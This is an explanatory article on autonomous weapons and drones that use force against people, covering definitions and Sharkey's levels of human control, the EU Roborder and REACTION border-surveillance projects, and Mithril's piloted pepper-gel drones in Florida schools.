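# Autonomous weapons and drones that use force against people without a human decision

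## What an autonomous weapon is, and where a human decision can sit

An autonomous weapon, once a person has switched it on, picks targets from what its sensors detect and applies force to them without further human action. Many warships already carry guns that find and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, and some armoured vehicles have similar protection. Certain "loitering" munitions, which circle over an area before they strike, also have a mode in which they pick and attack targets by themselves. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. The ICRC also sees growing military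 interest in using them against more kinds of targets and in more situations.

A person is harder to judge as a target than a missile. In 2019 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, said that a drone able to take action to stop people was "only a matter of time". Whether he was right depends on what counts as the drone taking action, because a drone can fly itself, find a person and follow them while a human decides whether to hurt them.

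### One use of force, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a drone with a thermal camera and a gun patrols the wire fence around an army's fuel store at night. A man walks up to the fence with something long in his hand. For the drone to shoot him, a guard or the drone's software has to detect him, classify him, select him as the target, approve the shot and fire it. Either may also be able to call off the shot until the last moment.

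A human decision matters least at the detection stage, because mistakes there don't hurt anyone yet. A guard watching the camera feed may miss a person, for example, or software may raise the alarm over a deer.

In classification, software labels the man an "intruder" or an "armed person" by comparing heat, shape and movement with a stored pattern, which the ICRC calls a target profile. A guard can also consider facts that no camera shows, such as that a repairman was due tonight, or that the farmer next door has lost a cow, so the long object may be a stick.

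If the guard selects the target, he chooses this particular man. When the software selects it instead, it applies a rule that a person wrote or accepted earlier without knowing anything about the man, who triggers that rule by walking to the fence. In the words of an ICRC explainer, it is "the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user".

Approval means that the gun does not fire until a person agrees. The value of that approval depends on what the guard can see and how long he has to decide. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from the premise that someone who simply presses "fire" when a computer prompts him, without clear awareness of what he is doing, exercises no real control. Campaigners have built their standard of "meaningful human control" on that premise. Once a guard has properly chosen the target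 and agreed to the shot, it makes little difference whether he or the software fires the gun a second later.

Suppose the man drops the stick and raises his hands. A guard with a stop button can spare him, but software will stop only if its makers gave it a pattern for recognizing surrender. Such a pattern is hard to write. The ICRC notes that soldiers have no single agreed way of surrendering, and that some people read a white flag as surrender and others as an offer to negotiate.

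Soldiers and lawyers divide this sequence differently. One American model lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. ICRC (2016) grouped searching, detecting, identifying and tracking under the word "select". Neither version makes approval a separate step, although much of the dispute over these weapons concerns it. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) use the American model to argue that where autonomy occurs in the sequence matters, as well as how much there is. They are far less troubled by software that tracks a man a guard has already identified than by software that finds a man for a guard to track.

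Three common phrases describe the guard's position. With a human *in the loop*, the drone cannot shoot until he approves or triggers that particular shot. With a human *on the loop*, also called supervised autonomy, the drone shoots by itself unless he is watching and stops it in time. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop the particular shot, because the guard has gone to bed, the radio link has failed or the designers gave him no way to intervene.

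### Sharkey's five levels

These phrases are coarse. In his contribution to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the report of an expert meeting in Geneva, Sharkey proposed a finer scale that ranks what the person does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, kept the wording almost unchanged but judged the levels more harshly.

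| Level | Sharkey's wording | At the fuel depot | His verdict in 2014 | His verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a human deliberates about a target before initiating any attack" | The guard studies the man and decides | Acceptable | The ideal |
| 2 | "program provides a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack" | The screen lists three people near the fence; the guard picks one, or none | Acceptable | Possibly acceptable |
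| 3 | "program selects target and a human must approve before attack" | A box appears around the man; the guard presses yes or no | Possibly acceptable | Unacceptable |
| 4 | "program selects target and a human has restricted time to veto" | A countdown runs, and the drone fires unless the guard stops it | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 5 | "program selects target and initiates attack without human involvement" | The drone fires, and the guard finds out afterwards | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

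Levels 1, 2 and 3 all keep a human in the loop, so the phrase covers both the arrangement that Sharkey considers ideal and one that he came to reject. An official's promise to keep "a human in the loop" is therefore a weak commitment.

Sharkey turned against level 3 because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. He cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. One experiment on missiles seems weak support for ruling out approval altogether. Sharkey's 2014 condition, that level 3 could be acceptable if the person had adequate time to deliberate, may be the better rule. The bias can also occur at level 2, where Sharkey warns that a hurried operator will be tempted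 to take the top item on a ranked list.

His objection to level 4 is partly legal. The law of war requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. At level 4, the attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so the man at the fence may be attacked even when it is doubtful whether he is a civilian.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) used a slightly modified version of the scale for a different purpose. They wanted "if-then" rules that would determine how much human control the law requires for each use of a weapon, based on its mission, location and way of working. Under such rules, a gun that defends a ship against missiles could lawfully operate at a lower level of human control than a drone over a village.

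The five lines do not settle how specific the person's choice has to be. Suppose the depot's commander deliberates for an hour and then launches the drone. He may have ordered it to hit one man he has watched cutting the wire, a particular van and whoever is inside, or anything warm that crosses the fence before dawn. All three orders follow careful human thought, and a generous reader could put them all at level 1, yet under the last one the software picks the victim. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American armed forces, treats an operator as having selected a target if he picked an individual or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Picking a general class, even a single model of tank, does not count.

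The wording of the levels does not cover whether anyone can still call off the attack. A commander could deliberate at length and then launch a weapon that nobody can recall. In his 2018 commentary, Sharkey closes this gap by requiring a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. Under the Pentagon's looser standard, a weapon is "operator-supervised" if operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That makes sense for a gun firing at a stream of incoming rockets, but if the target is a man alone at a fence, the first bullet may do all the damage before an operator can intervene.

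### The Red Cross and American definitions

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change has no obvious effect. The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention, after sensor data have matched a target profile. Lundgren and Wood treat these two definitions as versions of one "standard view", which many states, campaign groups and scholars share.

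The American text, however, focuses on what the machine can do without its operator, while the Red Cross emphasizes what the user does not know. In the latest Red Cross wording, from ICRC (2026), the person who activates the weapon cannot determine beforehand which people or things it will hit, or the precise time and place.

The Pentagon also has a middle category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the chosen target. The ICRC has no such category, but it does not consider a weapon autonomous for "locking on" to a target that a person has already defined. A drone that chases a vehicle its pilot has marked is therefore not autonomous under either definition, even if the pilot loses contact with the drone on the way.

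The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal weapons. The definition in the 2026 report of the United Nations expert group, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers only lethal systems, those capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". On a plain reading, that excludes a drone that sprays pepper gel at a crowd. Lundgren and Wood find the phrase too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. They prefer to ask whether the designers meant the weapon to be lethal.

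Their main complaint about the standard view is also that it is too broad. It covers missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radars and, read literally, attack dogs and human soldiers. It could even cover a chatbot that chooses strangers online and engages them with propaganda. Some writers have responded with narrower definitions. In 2022, Taddeo and Blanchard required an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. The British defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood reject these demanding definitions because they describe only machines that belong to science fiction or that no army could lawfully use.

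They propose a base definition that is close to the standard one but limited to machines. People using the definition then add whatever a given debate needs: which steps the machine performs alone, whether its designers meant it to kill, and whether it aims at people or objects. This approach seems right for drones that target people. Even Lundgren and Wood accept that the broad view works for discussing human control, and a narrower one would exclude crude machines from that discussion.

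### Pilots, mines and artificial intelligence

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot watches the video, chooses the person and fires. The aircraft may hold its height and fly home by itself, but autonomy in navigation does not count under the ICRC definition. An engineer could add a mode in which the same drone selects and fires by itself, so it is safer to ask which of a drone's functions are autonomous than to label the whole aircraft.

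Whether landmines are autonomous weapons is disputed. A pressure plate reacts to weight much as the depot drone reacts to heat, and nobody chooses the person who steps on it. The ICRC considers this enough to call mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive, but that only affects which approvals they need inside the Pentagon. A mine would still seem to fit the wording of the directive's definition. Excluding mines from the definition itself requires a stricter reading of "select", such as Taddeo and Blanchard's test of a goal-seeking agent, which a pressure plate arguably fails.

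The mine also shows that an autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. Neither definition mentions it, and the depot drone could run on a rule as simple as "fire at anything warm that moves inside the wire". Using artificial intelligence does not by itself make a system an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition excludes decision-support systems, which may use a great deal of it but only propose targets to people and control no weapon. Machine learning changes how well a commander can foresee the result of using a weapon. The ICRC thinks a weapon whose behaviour can keep changing after an attack begins would probably be unlawful in itself, because nobody could reliably direct it at a military target.

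### The law in war and in policing

International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, governs the use of force in war, and human rights law governs policing, including policing during a war. Humanitarian law imposes three basic duties on attackers. *Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants, military objects, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and never at people who are wounded or surrendering. *Proportionality* forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. *Precautions* are the feasible steps that commanders must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target.

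The ICRC gives an example close to the depot case. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected from attack, but if he steals them to help the enemy, soldiers may target him for as long as he takes part in hostilities. A camera would record the same behaviour in both cases. The legal duties bind people, not machines, so on the ICRC's reading a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must judge at that moment every strike it might carry out, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. The ICRC, which is pressing for a new treaty, considers this difficult, if not impossible, when the targets are human. But some participants at its 2014 meeting argued that such weapons can comply with the law when they perform simple tasks in predictable surroundings.

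Unlike soldiers in war, police officers may not attack anyone because of his status. The standards that bind them base the use of force on the threat a person poses at that moment. A drone that patrols a border in peacetime does police work, so a person who crosses in front of its camera is never a lawful target merely for being there.

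## Roborder, the European border drones that were only to watch

Sharkey made his prediction to a reporter asking about Roborder, a research project to patrol Europe's borders with unarmed robots. The Intercept, an American news site, published his comments in 2019, along with details from internal ethics papers that officials had released by mistake.

Roborder is short for "autonomous swarm of heterogeneous robots for border surveillance". Work began in May 2017 with funding from Horizon 2020, then the European Union's main research programme, which funded only research with an exclusively civil focus. According to *ROBORDER*, a profile of the project by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, the budget was €8.9 million, of which the EU contributed almost €8 million. CERTH, a research centre in Thessaloniki, coordinated the project. Its partners included drone makers,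 universities, the Hungarian and Northern Irish police, the Greek defence ministry and a NATO research centre.

### From camera to alert

The developers planned a fleet of quadcopters, small aeroplanes, ground vehicles, boats and submarines that could patrol alone or as a swarm, dividing up an area and combining their sensor data. The sensors were optical, infrared and thermal cameras, radar, and radio receivers that would locate suspects by their mobile-phone signals.

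*Public Final Activity Report* (Vrochidis, Kompatsiaris and colleagues, 2021) describes how the prototype worked. One supervisor set the goals of a patrol, and software turned them into routes and tasks for each vehicle. A detection program sorted objects in the camera footage into 13 classes, and a tracking program followed each object across the picture. The Intercept had reported that the cameras would identify people, guns and vehicles, among other things. Another program looked for suspicious activity and raised an alert once the signs passed a threshold. The operator saw the alert on a screen, with the object's speed and location, a prediction of the risk and a computed severity level.

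At that point a border guard took over. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes the system as supporting operators "in their decisions". A notice on the project's website, ROBORDER, says the Greek demonstration included the "immediate briefing and dispatch" of units. At the fuel depot, software would detect and classify the man at the fence, and a guard would decide whether to send someone but would have no shot to approve.

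It is less clear how much the software itself judged. The Intercept reported that, according to the developers, the robots would "independently decide" whether a person was a threat. The Detail's *ROBORDER* (2021), a Northern Irish investigation, and The Irish Times' *Border drone patrols on the way* later printed that phrase as a developer's own words, but it was the Intercept reporter's paraphrase. Kostas Ioannidis, the technical manager, said the system would identify an object as human and "nothing more", without recognizing faces or estimating anyone's age or skin colour. The finished prototype goes further than he described because it includes a severity level for alerts, though this only advises a guard how seriously to take them.

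The Intercept also asked Ioannidis about arming the system. He replied, "The robots don't have any authority to take any action against anyone," and said they would only monitor and give alerts.

### The ethics papers and "dual use"

Horizon 2020 allowed research on dual-use technology, which has both civil and military applications, as long as the project itself aimed at civil ones. In one of the papers The Intercept obtained, the developers wrote that Roborder had no potential for dual use. Ten pages later, asked whether their work involved dual-use items by European standards, they wrote that it did.

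The contradiction may be less damning than it looks, because the developers may have meant that they planned no military use, while admitting that an army could use some of their equipment. Reinhard Hutter, the outside ethics adviser they had hired, drew roughly that distinction when he found "some dual-use potential but no dual-use activity on the project". But he also wrote that Roborder "involves technology with military potential" and that its results could go back into the defence sector. *Blurred Lines*, an AlgorithmWatch article (Chiusi, 2024), quotes a further complaint from Hutter that he had not found the consequences of dual use "discussed and evaluated although many of them appear obvious".

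The developers argued that worries about their work ending up in the wrong hands did not apply, because they only wanted to develop and test the technology and would not sell it outside the EU during the project. But Stefanos Vrochidis, the project manager, told The Intercept that companies might later sell all or part of the result, "in Europe but also outside of Europe". A spokesperson for Horizon 2020 conceded that the EU could not control what happened to the technology afterwards.

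Chiusi reports in *The Automated Fortress Europe* that a market analysis for Roborder listed "military units" as potential users, and that members of the team presented the system to future officers of the Greek Navy. The European Commission replied that a military audience did not in itself call the project's civil character into question.

These papers are good evidence that armies might want Roborder, but much weaker evidence that anyone would arm it, because an army could use the drones just for surveillance.

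### A prototype that fell short

Tekever, a Portuguese drone maker that was to supply key equipment, left the project in December 2018. The pandemic then delayed the trials. A planned test on the Irish border never took place, though Ioannidis told The Detail that the team would simulate similar conditions elsewhere. Demonstrations were eventually held in Portugal, Bulgaria, Italy and Greece. In one scenario, the system had to detect ten people who crossed a border on foot and split into two groups of five.

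Vrochidis and colleagues rate most of the components at level 6 or 7 on the EU's nine-point technology readiness scale, where level 7 means a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. They rate the program that detects and tracks objects at 7 and the one that recognizes activities at 6. The hardware was less dependable. The ground vehicle's brakes failed during the second demonstration, so the team could not show it carrying and recharging a small drone.

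Official assessments of the trials conflict. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* states that the field demonstrations succeeded and validated the prototypes. Reviewers wrote in a consolidated report that the project had met most of its objectives, but that the demonstrations "fall short of achieving their intended outcome", which was to validate the platform. That report was later released after a request for documents, and AlgorithmWatch quoted it in November 2025. The reviewers' account deserves more weight because the CORDIS text summarizes the project's own reporting.

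Roborder ended on 31 August 2021 without a product ready for sale. Its partners had considered handing the rights to an outside organization or splitting the system into separate products. They chose instead to look for grants and loans to finish the work, and identified 23 calls for funding. Six law-enforcement agencies in the consortium signed letters expressing interest in using parts of the system.

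### REACTION, and Europe's border drones since 2022

Some of Roborder's technology went into REACTION, a project led by the Greek migration ministry. KIOS, a project partner at the University of Cyprus, says on its page *REACTION* that the project builds on the results of Roborder and two other projects. CERTH, which also works on REACTION, did not answer when journalists asked which parts of Roborder it had reused.

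The Greek migration minister presented REACTION, then a €3.7 million project, at a trade fair in September 2022. AlgorithmWatch's *Greece plans automated drones to spot people crossing border* describes a demonstration video in which two men walked beside a line across a field, each inside a box marked "person". When one of them moved closer to the line, his label changed to "person of interest", and the box followed him as he ran and jumped across. A presenter at the fair said that one of the drones on display could change course by itself to follow such a person. It was their only drone that could do this, because processing images on board was expensive and used a lot of power.

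Such a drone applies no force, so it is not a weapon. But its software can find people as well as track them, and its ability to find them troubles Lundgren and Wood. In the video, the software apparently singled out the man because he stood close to a line.

Border guards may still use force after a drone raises an alert. Amnesty International has described pushbacks, in which guards drive asylum seekers back over the border, as Greece's "de facto border policy". One of the REACTION scientists said he did not believe that Greek guards were pushing boats back to Turkey, but a younger member of the team admitted to AlgorithmWatch that he could not tell how the police would treat people after an alert. Keeping the drone unarmed and a human in the loop does not prevent harm by the guards themselves.

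REACTION was due to run for three years from November 2022, but the Greek Ministry of Citizen Protection's *Preliminary Public Consultation* (2026), dated 10 July, shows that it was still active. According to AlgorithmWatch, Greek authorities expect eventually to extend REACTION's technology to all drones used by the country's security and armed forces. That would bring technology descended from Roborder into military use, although the plan does not mention weapons.

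Other recent European projects concern surveillance. In August 2025 the EU's border agency, Frontex (2025), announced the end of a drone trial with the Bulgarian border police over 8,100 square kilometres. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that contractors would supply and fly the aircraft, equipped with sensors and communications tools. The Greek investigative outlet Solomon (2025) reported that other countries were copying the "Evros model", the long-range cameras, thermal sensors, drones and command centres that Greece installed along its land border with Turkey. *Border Surveillance on the Move to Enforce Restrictive Measures* (Chiusi, 2025) covers SEAGUARD and BorderForce, two EU research projects on mobile surveillance that began in late 2024.

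All of this equipment is for watching. But these examples cover only part of the world's borders, and they leave open whether any border force was using drones or towers that apply force in 2025 or 2026.

### Sharkey's argument, premise by premise

Sharkey gave The Intercept his reasons in the course of a conversation. Put in order, they make an argument with four premises:

1. Companies already sell armed drones.
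2. Software can already pick out people.
3. Adding a weapon to a drone that watches is easy.
4. A surge of migration would tempt governments to add one.

From these he concludes that it is only a matter of time before a drone can take action to stop people.

To support the claim that armed drones were on sale, Sharkey listed flying robots with Tasers, pepper spray and rubber bullets. The Intercept names no makers or buyers, but police and school drones that use force under a pilot do exist. This premise nearly makes the others unnecessary, because if a pilot can already pepper-spray someone from a drone, then a drone was already "able to take action to stop people" in 2019. For the remark to be a prediction, Sharkey must have meant something stronger. He may have meant that border forces would use such drones, or that the drones would act without a person's decision. His worry about combining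 these weapons with artificial intelligence suggests that he meant the second, at least in part.

Software can detect a human shape and draw a box around it. Telling which people are dangerous is much harder, and The Intercept noted in 2019 that automated threat detection was often inaccurate. There is little evidence that Roborder's developers solved this problem. They planned to recruit test participants from among their own employees and contacts, and officials blacked out the details of the tests before releasing the relevant paper to AlgorithmWatch. But a weapon can be aimed using only a box around a person, so it can be dangerous even without reliable threat detection. The premise is therefore true in the way that matters most for Sharkey's warning.

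As evidence that arming a drone is easy, he cited a Connecticut teenager who fitted one with a handgun and a flamethrower in 2015. This shows that a determined amateur can arm a single crude drone, but arming a fleet would probably be harder. A border agency would need aircraft that work in wind and darkness and hit the right person, and officers willing to take responsibility for the result. Roborder's partners had €8.9 million and still could not get their ground vehicle's brakes to work on the day.

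Sharkey said of the drones, "The current project does not propose to weaponize them," but he thought that mass migration could make the idea "just too tempting". That is a guess about politics. Governments certainly wanted the surveillance, as the funding for REACTION shows. But wanting to know who is crossing a border is very different from wanting a machine to hurt them, and the law on policing is an obstacle to arming the drones. Seven years after the interview, the published plans for Roborder's successor still describe a system that watches and warns. This is some evidence against Sharkey's guess, but a plan written in ordinary times is a poor guide to what a frightened government would do in a crisis.

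Even if all four premises are true, they show only what governments could do. They leave out decisions that could prevent it, such as a parliament banning armed border drones or a court stopping them. Sharkey presumably knew this, since he argued in 2012 that autonomous warfare could be prevented, so his "only a matter of time" makes more sense as a warning than as a forecast.

The argument also doesn't explain why anyone would remove the operator's approval. If a government had added a weapon to Roborder and changed nothing else, the software would have raised an alert and an operator would have decided whether to fire. That is level 3 on Sharkey's scale. Roborder would have become an autonomous weapon only if it could fire without that approval.

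The developers gave a possible reason in their final report. In a passage that AlgorithmWatch calls "extremely concerning", Vrochidis and colleagues describe a system in which "human operators contribute only for inspection and supervision purposes", with the smallest possible workload. This is a sensible way to save labour with unarmed drones, but with an armed swarm, one guard might have to judge alerts from a dozen machines at once, and an obvious way to keep up would be to let the machines act unless he objects. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise about the cost of human supervisors, which is probably stronger than the premise about migration because governments are tempted to save on staff every year.

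Ioannidis's assurance was accurate about Roborder, which had no weapons and no plans for any, but it resolves little of this. A machine's owner grants it "authority", and the developers had no say over later owners. Ioannidis admitted that someone could add facial recognition afterwards. The Commission told The Detail in 2021 that any later use would have to respect EU and national law, including the rules on dual-use goods. This legal requirement is a better safeguard than a developer's word, provided that somebody outside the project can see what it has built.

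### Cost-cutting and weak scrutiny

Hannah Couchman, a researcher at the British human rights group Liberty, told The Intercept that once such technology exists, officials see it as "a response to austerity" and a cheaper way to do a job, and introduce it without proper consultation or scrutiny by lawmakers. Her concern applied to unarmed drones too. She wanted people to ask first whether they should use the technology at all.

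On scrutiny, events have supported her view more than Sharkey's. The Police Service of Northern Ireland sat on Roborder's management board, yet the body that oversees the force told The Detail that it was "not routinely advised" of such research projects. *Automating EU Borders, Broken Checks and Balances* (Chiusi, 2024) describes more than a year of requests to the EU's research agency. The agency at first refused to explain how the project had measured the system's performance, citing public security and commercial interests, but later relented. It never released the early paper setting out how the system would operate. Roborder's partners also deliberately limited their publicity. According to the consolidated report, they had agreed that the public might wrongly see the project as a threat to privacy.

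Equipment can also stay in use after the experiment that justified it has ended. The researcher Lena Karamanidou studied Greek television footage from the Evros delta, where another EU project, ANDROMEDA, had tested surveillance technology. She found that the local police were still using the project's pylon, patrol boat and software platforms after the trial.

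## Police and school drones that use force under a pilot

Some police forces and schools already have human-controlled drones and robots that can hurt people. One of the most ambitious systems is Campus Guardian Angel, whose drones sit in boxes near the ceilings of Deltona High School in Florida. Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, sells the system, which it designed to confront a gunman before the police arrive. The entrepreneur Justin Marston and Bill King, a former Navy SEAL, founded the company in 2023. Marston had the idea after watching videos of small Ukrainian drones attacking Russian soldiers, as Jacobs reports in *Florida school to deploy security drones designed to stop school shooters mid-attack*.

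The drones carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, a thick form of pepper spray. Police call such weapons *less-lethal* because they are meant to stop or hurt people without killing them, though some occasionally kill.

### An alert, step by step

A staff member starts an alert by pressing a panic button or using an app. Marston says the drones come out only after a staff member has reported an "imminent threat to life" (Central Florida Public Media, *3 states are testing out drones as a way to stop school*, 2026). Florida and Georgia require all educators to wear alert buttons (Blad, *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, 2026), so many people can set off an alert.

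The alert goes to a control room in Austin, about 1,000 miles from Deltona. According to Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, one person there searches the school's security cameras for the best views, while a "threat tracker" finds the armed person and follows him from camera to camera. Four liaisons talk to the police, the teachers and whoever raised the alert. A tactical commander, usually someone who has rescued hostages in a special forces or police unit, directs the pilots. The Center Square reports that the team can mark the attacker on a three-dimensional map of the school, which police officers can open on phones or computers.

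The pilots then launch the nearest drones, in groups of three. Tampa Bay 28's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* reports 13 boxes at Deltona, each with three drones, in places such as the auditorium, the cafeteria and the gym. A company employee told the station that the first installation was not meant to protect the whole school. Each battery lasts 10 to 15 minutes. The drones cannot get through a closed door until a person opens it, but a lance on the drone can break a window that has no ballistic film.

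The pilots' response depends on what the attacker is doing. If a child is walking down a corridor with a gun, they can try to persuade him over two-way radio to put it down, Khristof Oborski, the company's director of tactical operations, said in Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026). *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (Prieur, 2025) gives Marston's account of the usual order of escalation. The pilots sound a siren and order the attacker to drop the gun and lie down. If he refuses, they cover him in pepper spray so that he can hardly see. If he still does not stop, they fly the drones into him at 50 or 60 miles per hour. When someone is already shooting people, Oborski said, the pilots go straight to the pepper spray or the ramming.

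Marston compares the impact to a blow from a baseball bat. Geo News puts a drone's weight at about two pounds, while The Washington Times (2025) puts it at four to six. At 60 miles per hour, a two-pound drone carries about three times the energy of a baseball pitched at 90, and a six-pound drone carries about eight times. A frame that breaks up on impact would absorb some of that energy, but a blow to the head could still do serious harm, especially to a child.

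Accounts of the other weapons differ. The Washington Times listed flash-bang grenades in November 2025. Blad mentions pepper balls, but Geo News reported in the same month as Blad that the drones fire no projectiles. According to Yona's *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?*, the company allegedly also discussed Tasers and pellet guns, but the school refused them for fear of hitting the wrong person.

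### State money and late installations

Florida's governor approved $557,000 in June 2025 for a drone trial in three school districts. The state chose Deltona High School, Boyd H. Anderson High School near Fort Lauderdale and Godby High School in Tallahassee. The Spokesman-Review's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* reports that the state added $564,000 for the following school year before the first drones had faced any emergency. Georgia's legislators set aside about $550,000 for five schools. John Adams Academy, a charter school in Colorado, is paying for its own system.

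The installations have run late. *Photos* (Hartman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the company expected the systems at all three Florida schools to be running by the end of that month. Deltona's drones were in place by the end of the school year, and in the autumn the school became the first in the country to use the system. Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026), an October article that draws on reports in the Wall Street Journal and USA Today, adds that at least five participating schools in Florida and Georgia did not yet have a working system. Troup County High School in Georgia was still waiting for its 24 drones in late September. In Broward County, where Boyd H. Anderson is located, a spokesperson said the district had not evaluated, endorsed or authorized any specific drone capability, including pepper spray. That is an odd position for a district in a trial of pepper-spraying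 drones, and it suggests that the state was more enthusiastic about the trial than the district was.

Marston acknowledges that nobody has used the drones in a real school shooting. The evidence that they work comes from exercises, many of them run by the company for police officers and officials. In one that the Wall Street Journal watched in October, two drones circled a dummy, as they would to distract a shooter, until an officer came in. Because the target was a dummy, the exercise didn't test the drones against someone who shoots at them or hides among fleeing students.

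Florida plans to count violent incidents at the schools, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. These measures would not show whether the drones can stop a gunman, because most schools will never be attacked by one. Charles Branas, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, told Straight Arrow that researchers could test whether the drones prevent shootings if someone funded the work. Such a study would probably need data from many schools over several years.

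### Who decides, and how long they have

King says that artificial intelligence does not operate the drones, and Marston says that humans fly all of them. A teacher detects the danger, the team in Austin classifies and selects the attacker, and a pilot applies the force under a commander. These drones, like other piloted drones, are therefore not autonomous weapons.

But the humans have very little time. The company's targets are to launch within 5 seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. The speed makes sense because, according to Marston, most of the shooting in these attacks happens in the first 120 seconds.

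If everything goes to plan, 45 seconds pass between the drones' arrival and the end of the attack. In that time the pilots may have to order the attacker to surrender, give him a chance to obey, spray him, see whether the gel has worked and then ram him. If the commander also needs a police officer's permission, he might take 5 seconds to get the officer's attention, 10 to describe what the cameras show and 5 to hear the answer. Those 20 seconds are almost half the time available, and asking again before the ramming would use nearly all the rest. He could ask while the drones are still on their way, but his team may not have found the attacker yet, in which case the officer would be agreeing to force against someone nobody had identified.

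The company seems to have loosened its rule on police authorization under this pressure. In November 2025 The Washington Times reported that only a sworn officer of the school district could authorize force against a shooter. In October 2026 Marston told USA Today that the company would ask the local police for permission but would not wait for it in an emergency. He may have changed the rule, or the newspaper may have oversimplified the earlier one. The drones are supposed to launch only when there is an imminent threat to life, which is always an emergency, so the exception covers every situation they are meant for. Under the later version, private employees in another state make the final decision.

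There is a decent argument for this arrangement. A team watching twenty cameras may know more about where the gunman is than an officer running down a corridor, and few people would want a pilot to hold back while children are being shot. But a police officer who pepper-sprays the wrong student answers to a department and ultimately to elected officials, and it is less clear who answers for a contractor's pilot. Marston admitted to DroneLife (2025) that many legal questions about liability remained open, and Yona asks whether a school would have the same kind of immunity from lawsuits as police officers. The company's insurance covers up to $5 million for each bystander injured by a flash grenade or pepper round.

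A human pilot can also pick the wrong target. Curtis Lavarello, who runs a school security consultancy, worries that a pilot might hit a fleeing student, or mistake a police officer for the attacker after a false alarm. Marston answers that his commanders have at least ten years' experience of hostage rescue and can tell who the suspect is and when he is about to shoot. That experience should help, but they gained most of it in the same room as the suspect. One reader quoted in Police1's *Can drones help police stop school shooters?* described the pilot's view as "looking through the straw of a drone camera feed".

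Dividing the work between a threat tracker and a pilot adds another risk. Once the tracker has marked a boy on the map, a pilot with a few seconds to act will probably trust the mark. People defer to confident colleagues as well as to machines (the latter is called automation bias), and they do both more when rushed. If software took over the tracker's job, the pilot would be in much the same position, but the mark might come from a program that had mistaken a phone for a pistol.

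Nothing suggests that Mithril plans such a change, and King says people find it reassuring that artificial intelligence does not fly the drones. Still, the company's own targets are a reason to make it, because a human pilot is slow compared with software. One Police1 reader argued for drones controlled by artificial intelligence because they would respond faster. Staffing is another reason. The Washington Times described a team of 12 people on watch around the clock. The company is building four rooms in Austin with space for six to eight teams, but it wants its drones in every school in the country. If thirty schools received hoax calls on the same day, most would be left without a crew, and software that could fly the first minute of each response would become more attractive.

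### Speed, officers' lives and the doubters

Supporters mostly argue that a drone down the hall could reach a gunman in seconds, while police usually take minutes to get to a school. The drone could help even without knocking him out. "If we can get a shooter to do anything besides shoot people, we're winning," King told Tampa Bay 28. Matt Dubnik, a Georgia legislator, thinks the drones could protect schools that have no police officer on campus.

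The drones may also protect officers. Chris Curran, a professor of education policy at the University of Florida, points out that a drone can enter a room first, so officers don't have to go in without knowing what is inside. Trevor Autrey, the deputy stationed at Deltona, expects the drones to show him where the attacker is and distract the attacker if Autrey has to confront him. Marston, who is not a neutral witness, says every officer who has seen a live demonstration would want drones as "wingmen".

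Robots may make force less deadly. An officer who fears for his life may shoot early, while a drone pilot in Austin is in no danger and can wait. Christian Van Sloun, Mithril's chief pilot, says his team does not mind losing a drone to gunfire. An attacker blinded by the drones may also be easier to arrest alive. Reducing deaths is probably the best reason to want such machines, and it applies fully to drones that a person flies.

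The speed argument is weaker for the 2022 school massacre in Uvalde, Texas, which helped inspire the company. A gunman killed 19 children and two teachers, and officers waited more than an hour to enter the classroom. Closed doors stop Mithril's drones, so the pilots would have needed a window they could break or someone to open the door. In other attacks, pilots may struggle to find the attacker. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that gunmen move very fast and that several teachers often press their buttons at once, which makes it hard to tell where the attack is. Laura Carno, who trains teachers to use firearms, warns that a killer can keep shooting despite distractions.

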